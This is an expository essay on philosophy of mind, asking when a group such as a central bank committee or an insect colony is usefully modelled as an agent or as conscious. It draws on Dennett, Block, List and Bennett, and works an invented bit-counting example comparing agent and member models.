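# When It Is Useful to Model a Collective as an Agent or as Conscious

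## What the question asks and the terms it uses

People describe groups in the words they use for single minds. Journalists write that a government believes a treaty will hold, and biologists write that an ant colony has chosen a nest. Philosophers study such sentences under the heading of collective intentionality. "Intentionality" is their word for the way beliefs, desires and intentions are about something. The philosopher Luke Roelofs writes in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* that explaining a group's actions by its beliefs and desires would be a large gain wherever it fits, but that where it does not fit we end up "entangling ourselves in unproductive metaphors".

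The question is when an observer learns more from describing a collective as an agent or as conscious than from the alternatives. An agent model predicts what a collective will do by assigning the whole a single set of beliefs and goals. The main alternative is a member model, which predicts this from the beliefs, goals and interactions of the individual people or ants in the collective. Using an agent model because it predicts behavior is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. A further question is whether it ever helps to regard a collective as conscious as well as an agent.

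### One committee, three descriptions

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the target interest rate for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Nineteen officials take part in its debates and twelve of them vote. On 28 October 2026 it held its target range at 3.75 to 4 percent, with inflation well above its goal of 2 percent. Suppose three commentators describe the committee that week. One writes that it believes inflation will fall, another that it wants to avoid a recession, and a third that it is worried.

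An observer can't predict what a committee will do from its belief that inflation will fall without also knowing its goal. If the goal is 2 percent inflation, a committee that expects inflation to come down at the present interest rate has no reason to raise the rate, but if it stops expecting that, a rise should follow. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) uses similar language. Chairman Kevin Warsh told reporters that "the Committee believes" more information will help it decide what policy would return inflation to 2 percent, and that it "will deliver price stability". An observer who takes these words as a belief and a goal can forecast that the committee will pause now and raise the rate later if the figures stay bad.

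Saying that a committee "wants to avoid a recession" is useful when its goals conflict. A committee that cared only about prices would keep raising rates until inflation fell, whatever happened to jobs, while one that also wanted to avoid a recession would stop sooner as unemployment rose. The Federal Reserve's mandate covers employment as well as prices, which gives the description some support. Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026) quotes Warsh as saying that the goal "in my view" is not to "throw people out of work", but this is weaker support than it seems because he was giving only his own view.

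The gap between a person and a committee is even wider for "is worried". According to WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026), a "vast majority" of the nineteen officials worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling. One of them, Christopher Waller, called himself "very, very concerned" in an interview reported in The Standard's *'Almost all' Fed policymakers saw further interest rate hikes as likely*, and he wanted a half-point rise in December, twice the usual step. So the individual officials are worried. If "the committee is worried" means that the committee thinks lasting inflation is likely and badly wants to prevent it, we can predict earlier or larger rises, but we could already predict those by attributing a belief and a desire to the committee. If it means that the committee feels something, it is hard to say what else we could predict.

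Investors watched the individual members closely. After a rate rise in September, futures prices implied a chance above 70 percent of another in October. Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* recounts that two voting members, John Williams and Philip Jefferson, then said the September rise had allowed time to assess the economy, and that the implied chance soon fell below 30 percent. This seems to favor the member model, but not decisively, because investors could also have heard the two men as spokesmen whose remarks were evidence of what the whole committee had come to think.

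### Agency, experience and access

Believing and wanting belong to agency, the capacity to act on beliefs and goals. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) defines an agent as something with internal states that represent how its environment is (its beliefs), states that represent how it would have the environment be (its desires), and a capacity to act on the environment in pursuit of those desires and in line with those beliefs. The definition does not mention brains or feelings, and both bats and robots meet it. Something can also meet the definition without being worth modelling as an agent. Even a thermostat might meet it, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating, but List adds that little is gained by viewing a thermostat this way when a plain mechanical explanation is available.

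The feeling of worry belongs to phenomenal consciousness. On the usual definition, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a table. Ned Block (1995) admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. He can only offer the synonym "experience" and point to examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain.

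Block's main purpose was to distinguish experience from what he called access consciousness, which people easily mistake for it. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not insist on speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

Block offers an imaginary case of access without experience, based on a real condition called blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say that they see nothing in one region of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they tend to guess correctly. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that he just knows a line is there without any visual experience of it. As an example of experience without access, Block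 describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

These cases are limited as evidence. Block grants that the self-prompting patient apparently does not exist, and the drill case depends on trusting introspection. One could also object that the noise was available for use all along and the listener just had not used it. But if the cases are even coherent, "has access to" and "experiences" mean different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. *What it might be like to be a group agent* reports that Block's distinction is widely endorsed but that how to draw it is disputed. Some reject the distinction itself, including Dennett, who, on List's simplified account, holds that once we have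 explained everything a system does, no experience is left over to explain.

Agency is distinct from both access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. A thermostat, if it counts as an agent at all, lacks access consciousness because it has nothing it could use as a premise in reasoning. Block describes an animal whose brain damage has destroyed reasoning and the rational control of action but has conceivably spared experience. This animal would have phenomenal consciousness but would hardly be an agent.

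For collectives, the access question is the easy one. List thinks that groups can literally be aware of things, and that we can say which facts the FBI is aware of in an investigation. He also compares his university's vacations, when it responds only to emergencies, to sleep. The interest-rate committee is another example of a group with access to information. At its September meeting it had a staff estimate that consumer prices had risen 3.8 percent over the year to August, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Members could argue from that figure, consider it when voting and cite it in public. If one official had known the figure and kept it to himself, it would have been available to him but not to the committee. None of this bears on whether there is anything it is like to be the committee.

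### Two readings of a sentence about a group

Some sentences about groups can be read either distributively or collectively. On the distributive reading, the sentence is equivalent to a series of sentences about the individuals. Roelofs takes an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which some people in a park expected rain, did not want to get wet and ran to a gazebo. This may mean only that each person expected rain, hoped to stay dry and ran. On the collective reading, there is no such equivalence. For example, "The court believed that the defendant had committed the act, and decided on a harsh punishment" can be true even if most of the judges do not hold all the beliefs and wishes it attributes to the court.

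Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Begleittext zum Beschluss der US-Notenbank* (2026) reprints in full the official statement on the October decision, which includes the sentence "The Committee decided to maintain the target range". The vote was 10 to 2, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack preferring a rise of a quarter point, so the sentence is true if read collectively but false of two voters if read distributively. The two readings also differ when voters agree. In September the committee voted unanimously to ratify its trading desk's transactions, but no individual voter ratified them, because ratifying was an act of the committee. "A vast majority worried", by contrast, is a count of individuals, and rewording it as "the committee is worried" changes the reading without any new evidence.

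A collective reading does not imply that the group is an agent. Searle also imagined the same people making the same dash across the park as dancers in an outdoor performance. Unlike the picnickers, the dancers are doing something together. But people can dance together, or carry a piano downstairs, without the group having a single centre of belief and desire. List calls this joint agency and distinguishes it from group agency. Members of a group also need not share its aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a graduate student who works on rockets. The United States funds his work to win the space race, but the student, though part of the country, cares about his career and his mortgage.

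When "the committee expects more inflation" is shorthand for what most members expect, a correct forecast based on it counts as evidence for the model of the individual members, rather than for a model of the committee as an agent.

### From crowds to colonies

Some collectives fit an agent model better than others. On List's view, the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at a given moment lack the necessary organisation, and a crowd running from the rain lacks it too. A market is harder to classify. When the minutes of the October meeting came out, futures prices implied a nearly 95 percent chance of a December rise, and it is natural to say that the market believed a rise was coming. This does resemble a belief, but it is much harder to name anything the market wanted, or did to get it, so by List's definition the market has at best part of what an agent needs.

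Committees have rules that turn many opinions into one decision. Firms have such rules too, along with budgets and staff to carry out the decisions, and economists routinely model a firm as maximising a single quantity. List remarks that corporations often fit the textbook picture of the self-interested rational actor better than most humans do. A state contains many committees and agencies, which may pursue different goals, and many members like the rocket student. In an insect colony, the members are far simpler than the whole appears to be, so a member model has to be based on the insects' rules of behaviour rather than their opinions.

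### Three claims of different strength

"It is useful to model this committee as an agent" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The practical claim is advice to model a collective as an agent or as conscious because doing so gives better results. List makes a claim of this kind about social science in his summary of his book with the philosopher Philip Pettit. He writes that good method often requires ascribing beliefs and goals to groups and not merely to individuals. One can follow the advice without believing anything about what groups really are. For example, a diplomat who knows nothing of the quarrels inside a foreign cabinet may treat the country as one actor simply because he has no better model.

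The evidential claim is that success in modelling a collective as an agent is evidence that it is one. List argues that our best theories of certain social phenomena, such as the behaviour of firms in markets, attribute beliefs and desires to collectives. He adds that we should accept the existence of whatever our best theories refer to, unless we find a reason not to, and concludes that we should provisionally accept that there are group agents. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is an empirical claim about which theories are best. If a theory that mentioned only the members did equally well, it would remove this support for group agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the presumption that a group has a mind no longer holds once its members' attitudes wholly explain its rational behaviour. The diplomat's success is likewise poor evidence,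 because he never tried a members-only model.

The constitutive claim is the strongest. It holds that being an agent is nothing more than being successfully modelled as one, so there is no further fact for the evidence to support. Its defenders have to say what kind of success counts and which competing models it is measured against. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the committee would stop being an agent if someone built a model of its individual members that predicted its votes better.

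All three claims can also be made about consciousness, but the constitutive one is much harder to believe there. List defines agency by how a system functions, so it is at least plausible that a good enough functional model of a system captures everything about its agency. Block takes experience to be distinct from any function. If he is right, we could forecast every vote by modelling the committee as worried and still not know whether it felt anything.

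### Useful for what

A model can be useful for prediction, explanation, control or negotiation, and the best model for one purpose may be a poor one for another. Explaining the October pause means citing reasons, and the minutes record several, including the need to see how the September rise was working through the economy. For control, someone who wants a different decision could treat the committee as an agent and give it new information, or could focus on its members and try to change who sits on it. Negotiation requires a party that can make a promise and be held to it. "The Committee will deliver price stability" is a commitment by the body that remains in force when a member leaves. It could make sense to treat the committee as a single party in negotiation even if studying its members individually gave the best forecasts of its votes.

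We judge a model's usefulness mainly by its predictions, because they are the easiest to check. If two models give different odds that the committee will raise the rate in December, we can score both against what the committee does. Explanations are harder to score, because after almost any vote we can tell a plausible story about what a committee believed and wanted.

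## How the intentional stance works and what counts as success

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, also puts prediction first. He grants that we interpret people for many other reasons, such as to sympathise with them or to organise our memories, but claims that we could do none of this if we could not predict fairly well what they will do. His examples are mostly single people, animals and machines, but his conditions apply to any system, so we can ask whether a committee or a colony meets them.

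### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced his three stances with the example of a chess-playing computer whose human opponent wants to predict its next move.

One way to predict the machine's reply is to take the physical stance. The opponent would establish the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of his own move through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. In practice we use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, as when we correctly predict that a machine won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

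From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. If he has the program, he can work out the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. We take the same stance when we look at an alarm clock's dial to see when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Design-stance predictions fail when the mechanism breaks. They also become impractical as designs grow, and by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict this way.

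An opponent who takes the intentional stance supposes that the machine has the goal of winning and information about the rules and the position, so he expects it to make the best move. This is riskier than the design stance, because he assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working. The stance seldom singles out one move, but it rules out most of them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. With people, too, the stance works better for coarse predictions than for fine ones. We may be quite sure that a politician will side with the unions against his party, even though nobody can predict the exact words of his speech.

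A person can take all three stances toward the same machine, using the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

### Attributing beliefs and desires

*True Believers* sets out a procedure with four steps. First, you decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Second, you work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, without looking inside it for them. Third, you work out what desires it ought to have on the same basis. Fourth, you predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

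Dennett's rule of thumb for working out a system's beliefs is to attribute to it all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If we saw a man watch someone load a gun, we wouldn't accept his claim that he didn't know it was loaded. But we wouldn't expect him to know how many people in the room wore glasses, because he had no reason to care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which mostly consists of true beliefs. For example, someone might believe something false because Jones told him so, and he knows that Jones is clever and had no wish to deceive him. People's basic desires are familiar ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We then attribute desires for whatever the person thinks will bring these about.

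The rule about beliefs applies easily to the interest-rate committee. Its staff gave it an inflation estimate that bore directly on its goal, so we attribute to it a belief in roughly that figure. Desires are harder to attribute, since a committee doesn't get hungry or feel pain, and we have to infer what it ought to want from its legal mandate and public statements. Dennett points out that people can use language to express desires far more specific than any we could otherwise attribute to them, but that putting desires into words also pushes people to be more specific than they were. Someone who has declared exactly what he wants, and who keeps his word, then has an interest in getting exactly that. Similarly, we could hardly have told from a central bank's decisions alone that it wanted 2 percent inflation and not 2.3, but once it has announced a goal of 2 percent, it has a reason to hit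 it.

We start by assuming that a person is perfectly rational and lower our estimate when predictions fail. Dennett observes that in practice we question the person's rationality last. We first suppose that the person hadn't heard or didn't know something, or that we had their priorities wrong. This flexibility is a danger because, with enough adjustments, a set of beliefs and desires can fit any behaviour. Dennett answers that an interpretation becomes suspect once its defender needs increasingly far-fetched explanations, for example that a woman didn't think the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. He gives no measure of when an explanation is too far-fetched, which is one reason others have since built formal versions of the stance.

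### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett defends the constitutive claim that being a believer is nothing more than being an intentional system, one whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance. One worry, which he raises himself, is that this definition counts everything as a believer. His example is the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

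Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A commentator can treat a committee the same way. If he waits for each decision before reporting that the committee wanted it, he will never be wrong, but he won't have predicted anything.

A thermostat does slightly better, since we might grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But Dennett points out that even this is generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so what its states are about depends entirely on what it is connected to. We can say only that it believes something is too much one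 way or the other, and believes it should do a certain thing about it.

Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye to recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He adds some geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the inside of the device more complicated, gives its belief-like states more to do, and makes the device harder to use for anything else. If we moved the improved thermostat to a water tank, it would detect the change and respond, which a simple thermostat wouldn't do. As the device becomes suited to fewer other jobs, there are fewer things its states could be about, until in practice only one interpretation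 fits. At that point, Dennett says, we can say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

A system whose behaviour the stance predicts in many different situations must have a rich internal organisation, since nothing simple could behave that way. A definition in terms of prediction therefore doesn't ignore what goes on inside, as critics often complain. Dennett finds no point on the scale from thermostat to person at which real belief begins. The committee is well along this scale. It takes in surveys, prices, staff forecasts and reports from businesses, and it is hard to imagine the same internal organisation regulating something other than an economy.

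### What the Martians would miss

One problem with the lectern test is that its result depends on what the observer already knows, which varies between observers. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining Martians so intelligent that they understand humans as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without needing to attribute beliefs to anyone. If being a believer means that the stance is useful, it seems that we are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

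Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by countless other people, would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market. Anyone who doesn't see what these movements have in common misses a real pattern.

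He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home and to drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate such things as the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success would look like magic to him.

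The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently, but to sum up the results they would still have to group those movements together as ways of ordering shares, and nothing in their physics groups them that way. Dennett admits that his story has another flaw, because a Martian who has entered a contest must already think of his opponent as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett takes this to show that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they deal with.

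Suppose an analyst, in the Martian's place, knows each member of the interest-rate committee so well that she can predict every vote, and does so better than we can by treating the committee as a single agent. By Dennett's reasoning, the committee can still be an intentional system. It depends on whether her forecasts leave out a pattern at the level of the committee. They do if quite different members, given the same figures and mandate, would have reached much the same decisions. But if replacing two or three members would greatly change the decisions, she has missed very little.

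### Compression as the mark of a real pattern

By 1991 Dennett wanted a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He begins with six pictures, which he calls frames, each made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The same program printed every frame by filling each row with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars. It then added a different amount of random noise to each frame. In the clearest frame the bars are almost perfect, and in the worst the noise hides them completely.

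The crudest way to send one of these frames to someone else is dot by dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no piece of information). This works even for a frame with no order in it. The clearest frame can be described much more briefly by giving the rule of ten black and ten white and listing the few dots that break it. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows, and for the worst frame the rule plus its exceptions is no shorter than the dot-by-dot listing. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will preserve it. A pattern therefore exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by a verbatim copy.

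A pattern can exist even if nobody has found the description that captures it. If we rewrote one of the noisier frames as a string of hexadecimal digits, we would see no pattern in it, but a creature with other senses might. We also can't shorten the description by naming the frames A to F and sending just one letter, because a general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and each name would take 900 bits.

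Often we don't want an exact copy anyway. Two of the frames have 25 percent noise in different places, and for many purposes "bars with 25 percent noise" is all we need to know about either. Attributing beliefs and desires similarly leaves out a great deal and gets some things wrong, but we accept the errors because the description is so much easier to use.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, comes closer to the case of beliefs. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. At each step, one rule determines every cell's next state from how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's whole future without error. Yet people who watch the grid soon start talking about objects.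 A "glider" is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" is a group that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. This way of talking amounts to the design stance. Predicting in these terms is much quicker than calculating every cell, but it sometimes fails when stray patterns interfere.

In principle, someone could build a working computer of about ten trillion cells out of gliders and eaters in Conway's Game of Life, and program it to play chess. An observer who recognised the chess computer could ignore the cells and ask which move would be best. Dennett points out that working out a good move in one's head takes far less work than calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Predictions from the physical stance are never wrong in this world and no facts are hidden, so the pattern described from the intentional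 stance can't be a substitute for missing facts.

However, this criterion is too easy to meet. "The lectern wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of the lectern's positions at every moment, so it counts as describing a real pattern. But "the lectern stays where it is" describes the same pattern more briefly, and "wants" adds no information. To rule out attributing desires to the lectern, we need to compare the agent description with the best non-agent description as well as with the raw data.

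Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes a method that makes this comparison. It adds the number of bits needed to state a model to the number needed to correct the model's mistakes, and prefers the model with the lowest total. His example is the string 0110111001101110. In a simplified count that uses one bit per wrong digit and ignores the instruction to repeat, the model "01, eight times" takes 2 bits to state and 10 to correct, for a total of 12. The model "01101111, twice" takes 8 bits to state and 2 to correct, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. The second model has the lowest total of these three, but the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, and a model that Gładziejewski does not list, "01101110, twice", needs only 8 bits and no corrections. An agent model of a committee could likewise come out best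 only because nobody had thought of a better one. No general method can rule this out, because no procedure can compute the shortest description of every string.

### Two good interpretations of the same person

The same data can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but his rule takes much more work. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one. Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich by making more bets with less effort, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

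The same two men then interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but idealise her differently, so their predictions sometimes differ. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, this doesn't prove that his interpretation is the true one, because Jones can put his failure down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If each man is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his scheme, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs Ella really has.

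In *True Believers*, Dennett called this possibility important in theory but negligible in practice for human beings, because people are so complex. He compared the problem to breaking a code, where more coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. This is less reassuring for collectives. A person gives us evidence all day, while the interest-rate committee meets eight times a year and mostly chooses between raising, lowering and holding rates. One analyst might treat it as trying to reach 2 percent inflation and another as trying never to surprise the markets, and their predictions could be equally good for years. Both models would be useful, but it would be rash to conclude from either model's success that the committee really has the goal that model attributes to it.

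### Between realism and instrumentalism

A realist about beliefs thinks that they really exist, while an instrumentalist thinks that talk of beliefs is only a tool for prediction. Dennett's early wording is close to instrumentalism. In 1971, he wrote that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that by his definition such a system need not really have beliefs. Ten years later, he called anything we can predict well by using the stance a believer "in the fullest sense". He now said that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

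People still often attribute the earlier view to Dennett. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of *True Believers* for AI safety researchers, concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, although how well an agent model works for a given observer is a matter of fact. But in 1981 Dennett said he wanted to discourage the reading on which something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He does let the observer choose between patterns that all really exist.

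Dennett compares his view of belief with those of four other philosophers. Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a clearer pattern of structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett thinks that the pattern in behaviour could exist without that match. Donald Davidson is nearer to Dennett, but he treats the differences between rival interpretations as harmless, like those between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, whereas Dennett thinks that rival interpretations can make different predictions. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find something so much better that we will stop talking about beliefs. Dennett considers this a hunch, since a neural description could be more accurate but too cumbersome to use. Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett replies that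 people have got rich by selling astrology but never by betting on it, whereas they have got rich by betting on predictions based on beliefs and desires.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but physicists need it and nobody can choose where it is. One critic objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett calls his position mild realism, but at the end of *Real Patterns* he declines to say whether it is a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism, because he finds the view clearer than the labels. Gładziejewski counts him as a moderate realist, which seems fair as long as we remember that the pattern is what is real, and that there may be more than one pattern.

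### The right behaviour from the wrong insides

If being a believer only means being predictable in a certain way, the wrong sort of thing might qualify. The best-known attempt to show this is Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they work differently inside.

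His example is a machine that holds typed conversations. From all possible conversations of up to an hour, people pick out those in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person, and store them in the machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. We could predict its replies by supposing that it believes what a sensible person would believe. But it only looks up replies, and any intelligence seems to belong to the people who picked out the conversations.

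Going by *True Believers*, Dennett would probably reply that no such machine could exist. He stresses there how quickly the number of possibilities grows as a system has to cope with more. If a conversation has only twenty exchanges and the questioner can choose from just a thousand remarks each time, the table needs a different entry for each of 10^60 conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything of a realistic size that talks this well must generate its replies from some compact set of principles, so it is not Block's machine.

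This is a good reason to trust the stance in practice, but it doesn't really answer Block's point. Dennett says what it is to be a believer, and such a claim should hold for imaginary machines as well as buildable ones. He could say that the machine would have beliefs if it existed, but many people will find that hard to accept. *Real Patterns* even gives him a reason to say this, because attributing beliefs to the machine would describe its replies far more briefly than the table does. *Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a different answer, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, the example no longer shows that we have to look inside.

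In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a different case, a kind of marionette whose body moves and speaks just as a person would, but a distant computer controls everything it does by radio. The intentional stance predicts the body's behaviour very well, yet it seems wrong to say that the body itself believes anything. Dennett would probably reply that the believer is the body and the computer together. For him, an internal feature counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system, and a controller can play that role from far away. On this view, we can no longer tell where the believer begins and ends from the fact that we can predict something's behaviour.

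This matters for collectives because some are controlled from outside, like marionettes. A subsidiary's board may vote exactly as the parent company instructs. An observer can predict its votes by attributing goals to it, but only until the parent is sold to someone with other plans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises the general problem in a comment on jbkjr's summary. Even if a system has behaved like an agent in every situation so far, that doesn't explain why it should do so in a new one. jbkjr replies that we can require the model to work in new situations too, and that building such a model means making assumptions about how the system works inside. Dennett could accept this and treat facts about the board's inner workings as evidence about what it will do, whereas Block thinks such facts settle whether the board has any intelligence at all.

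### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agrees with most of Dennett's view but thinks it is too permissive. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. A good answer, he thinks, is that mental terms group together episodes that have nothing else in common. He calls this the unity condition, and he would allow talk of beliefs and desires only where it is met. He doesn't think we can justify such talk just by saying that we don't know the chemistry, or that we may look at the animal however we please.

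If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we don't need beliefs and desires to explain it. Another animal might run, climb, swim or kill in response to various smells, sounds and sights. These occasions are alike only in that the animal could do something to get food, or was in a situation very like one in which it could, and all that its movements have in common is that they tend to get it food. Since we can't describe what unites the episodes without mentioning food, Bennett says we may attribute to the animal a desire for food and a belief about how to get it. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

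Bennett uses the same idea to decide which beliefs and desires to attribute. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry. It may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To support the richer interpretation, we need cases in which the cry would lead them to do something else that makes sense if a leopard is nearby, instead of climbing a tree.

Replying to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) objects that what one theorist regards as a unifying concept, another will regard as shorthand for a long list of separate reflexes. He also denies that there is a line between genuine intentional systems and the rest. He sees only a difference of degree between "doltish and habit-bound" engineers and brilliant ones, and he asks how flexible a system would have to be before it counted. He accepts the rules about food and leopards,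 but thinks they already follow from his own requirements to assume rationality and to attribute no more than the facts demand.

The two are closer than this exchange suggests. Both think the attribution has to support predictions about behaviour we haven't yet seen. Bennett's example is an animal that has found food in many ways and now could get it only by digging, which nobody has seen it do. We have grounds to expect it to dig if evolution has given it many mechanisms for getting food, or if it can learn from experience what brings food. A list of its past reflexes wouldn't give us grounds to expect this.

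We can ask the same of a committee. Suppose a central bank had always raised its interest rate when inflation went above a certain figure and lowered it when inflation fell. A simple rule would then predict its behavior as well as attributing goals to it would, and by Bennett's standard we would have no more reason to attribute goals to the bank than to the sea creature. But suppose prices are falling, the rate is already near zero, and the bank has never faced this before. The rule no longer gives a useful prediction, because the rate can't go much lower. An observer who thinks the bank wants stable prices, and knows what else it has the power to do, can predict that it will try something new, such as buying bonds.

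## Measuring whether an agent model predicts better

A central bank that follows a fixed rule and one that wants stable prices may make the same decisions for decades. An observer who prefers one description needs a way to show that it predicts better. A common method scores a forecast by the probability p it gave to what then happened. The score is −log₂ p bits, and lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 1 bit whatever happens, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.15 bits if it comes true and 3.32 bits if it doesn't. Minimum description length, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced and Gładziejewski describes, also counts the bits needed to state the model, so a model can't get the best score just because someone wrote the past decisions into it.

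### A committee in bits

In this invented example, a committee of seven votes each week on whether to open a river gate, and an observer can predict the result in three ways. If she guesses, she needs 1 bit to record each decision. She can instead use an agent model, which assumes that the committee wants to prevent flooding and believes the river readings it receives. This model takes 10 bits to state and is right 90 percent of the time, so she then needs an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.469 bits, to record each decision. Her third option is a member model, which describes how each of the seven tends to vote. It takes 75 bits to state and is right 98 percent of the time, which reduces the average to 0.141 bits per decision.

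| Decisions | Guessing | Agent model | Member model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.7 | 76.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 33.5 | 82.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 56.9 | 89.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 103.8 | 103.2 |
| 400 | 400 | 197.6 | 131.4 |

The agent model uses 0.531 fewer bits per decision than guessing, so by the 19th decision it has offset its 10 bits and has the lowest total. The member model's total falls below that of guessing at the 88th decision and below the agent model's at the 199th.

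The member model is more accurate throughout. But after 50 decisions, its description of the members is longer than a plain list of the committee's decisions, and a record that short can hardly support so much detail. Which model is better therefore depends on the amount of data.

The result also depends on how much the observer already knows about the members. If the observer has worked with these seven people and needs only 5 more bits to describe them, the member model does better from the first decision. Turnover makes it do worse, because each newcomer has to be described. If the 75 bits divide evenly among the members, each newcomer adds about 10.7 bits, and the member model takes 33 decisions to save that many. If members are replaced more often than once every 33 decisions, it never catches up with the agent model, provided that the committee keeps the same goal. A weekly committee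 takes about eight months to make 33 decisions. A central bank that meets eight times a year takes four years, and would need about twenty-five years to reach its 199th decision.

### Agents against devices

The observer of the river committee knew which goal to try, but usually she wouldn't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses this by comparing whole families of models. It calls descriptions that map inputs directly to outputs devices, and descriptions that specify the system's goal agents. It leaves out the design stance.

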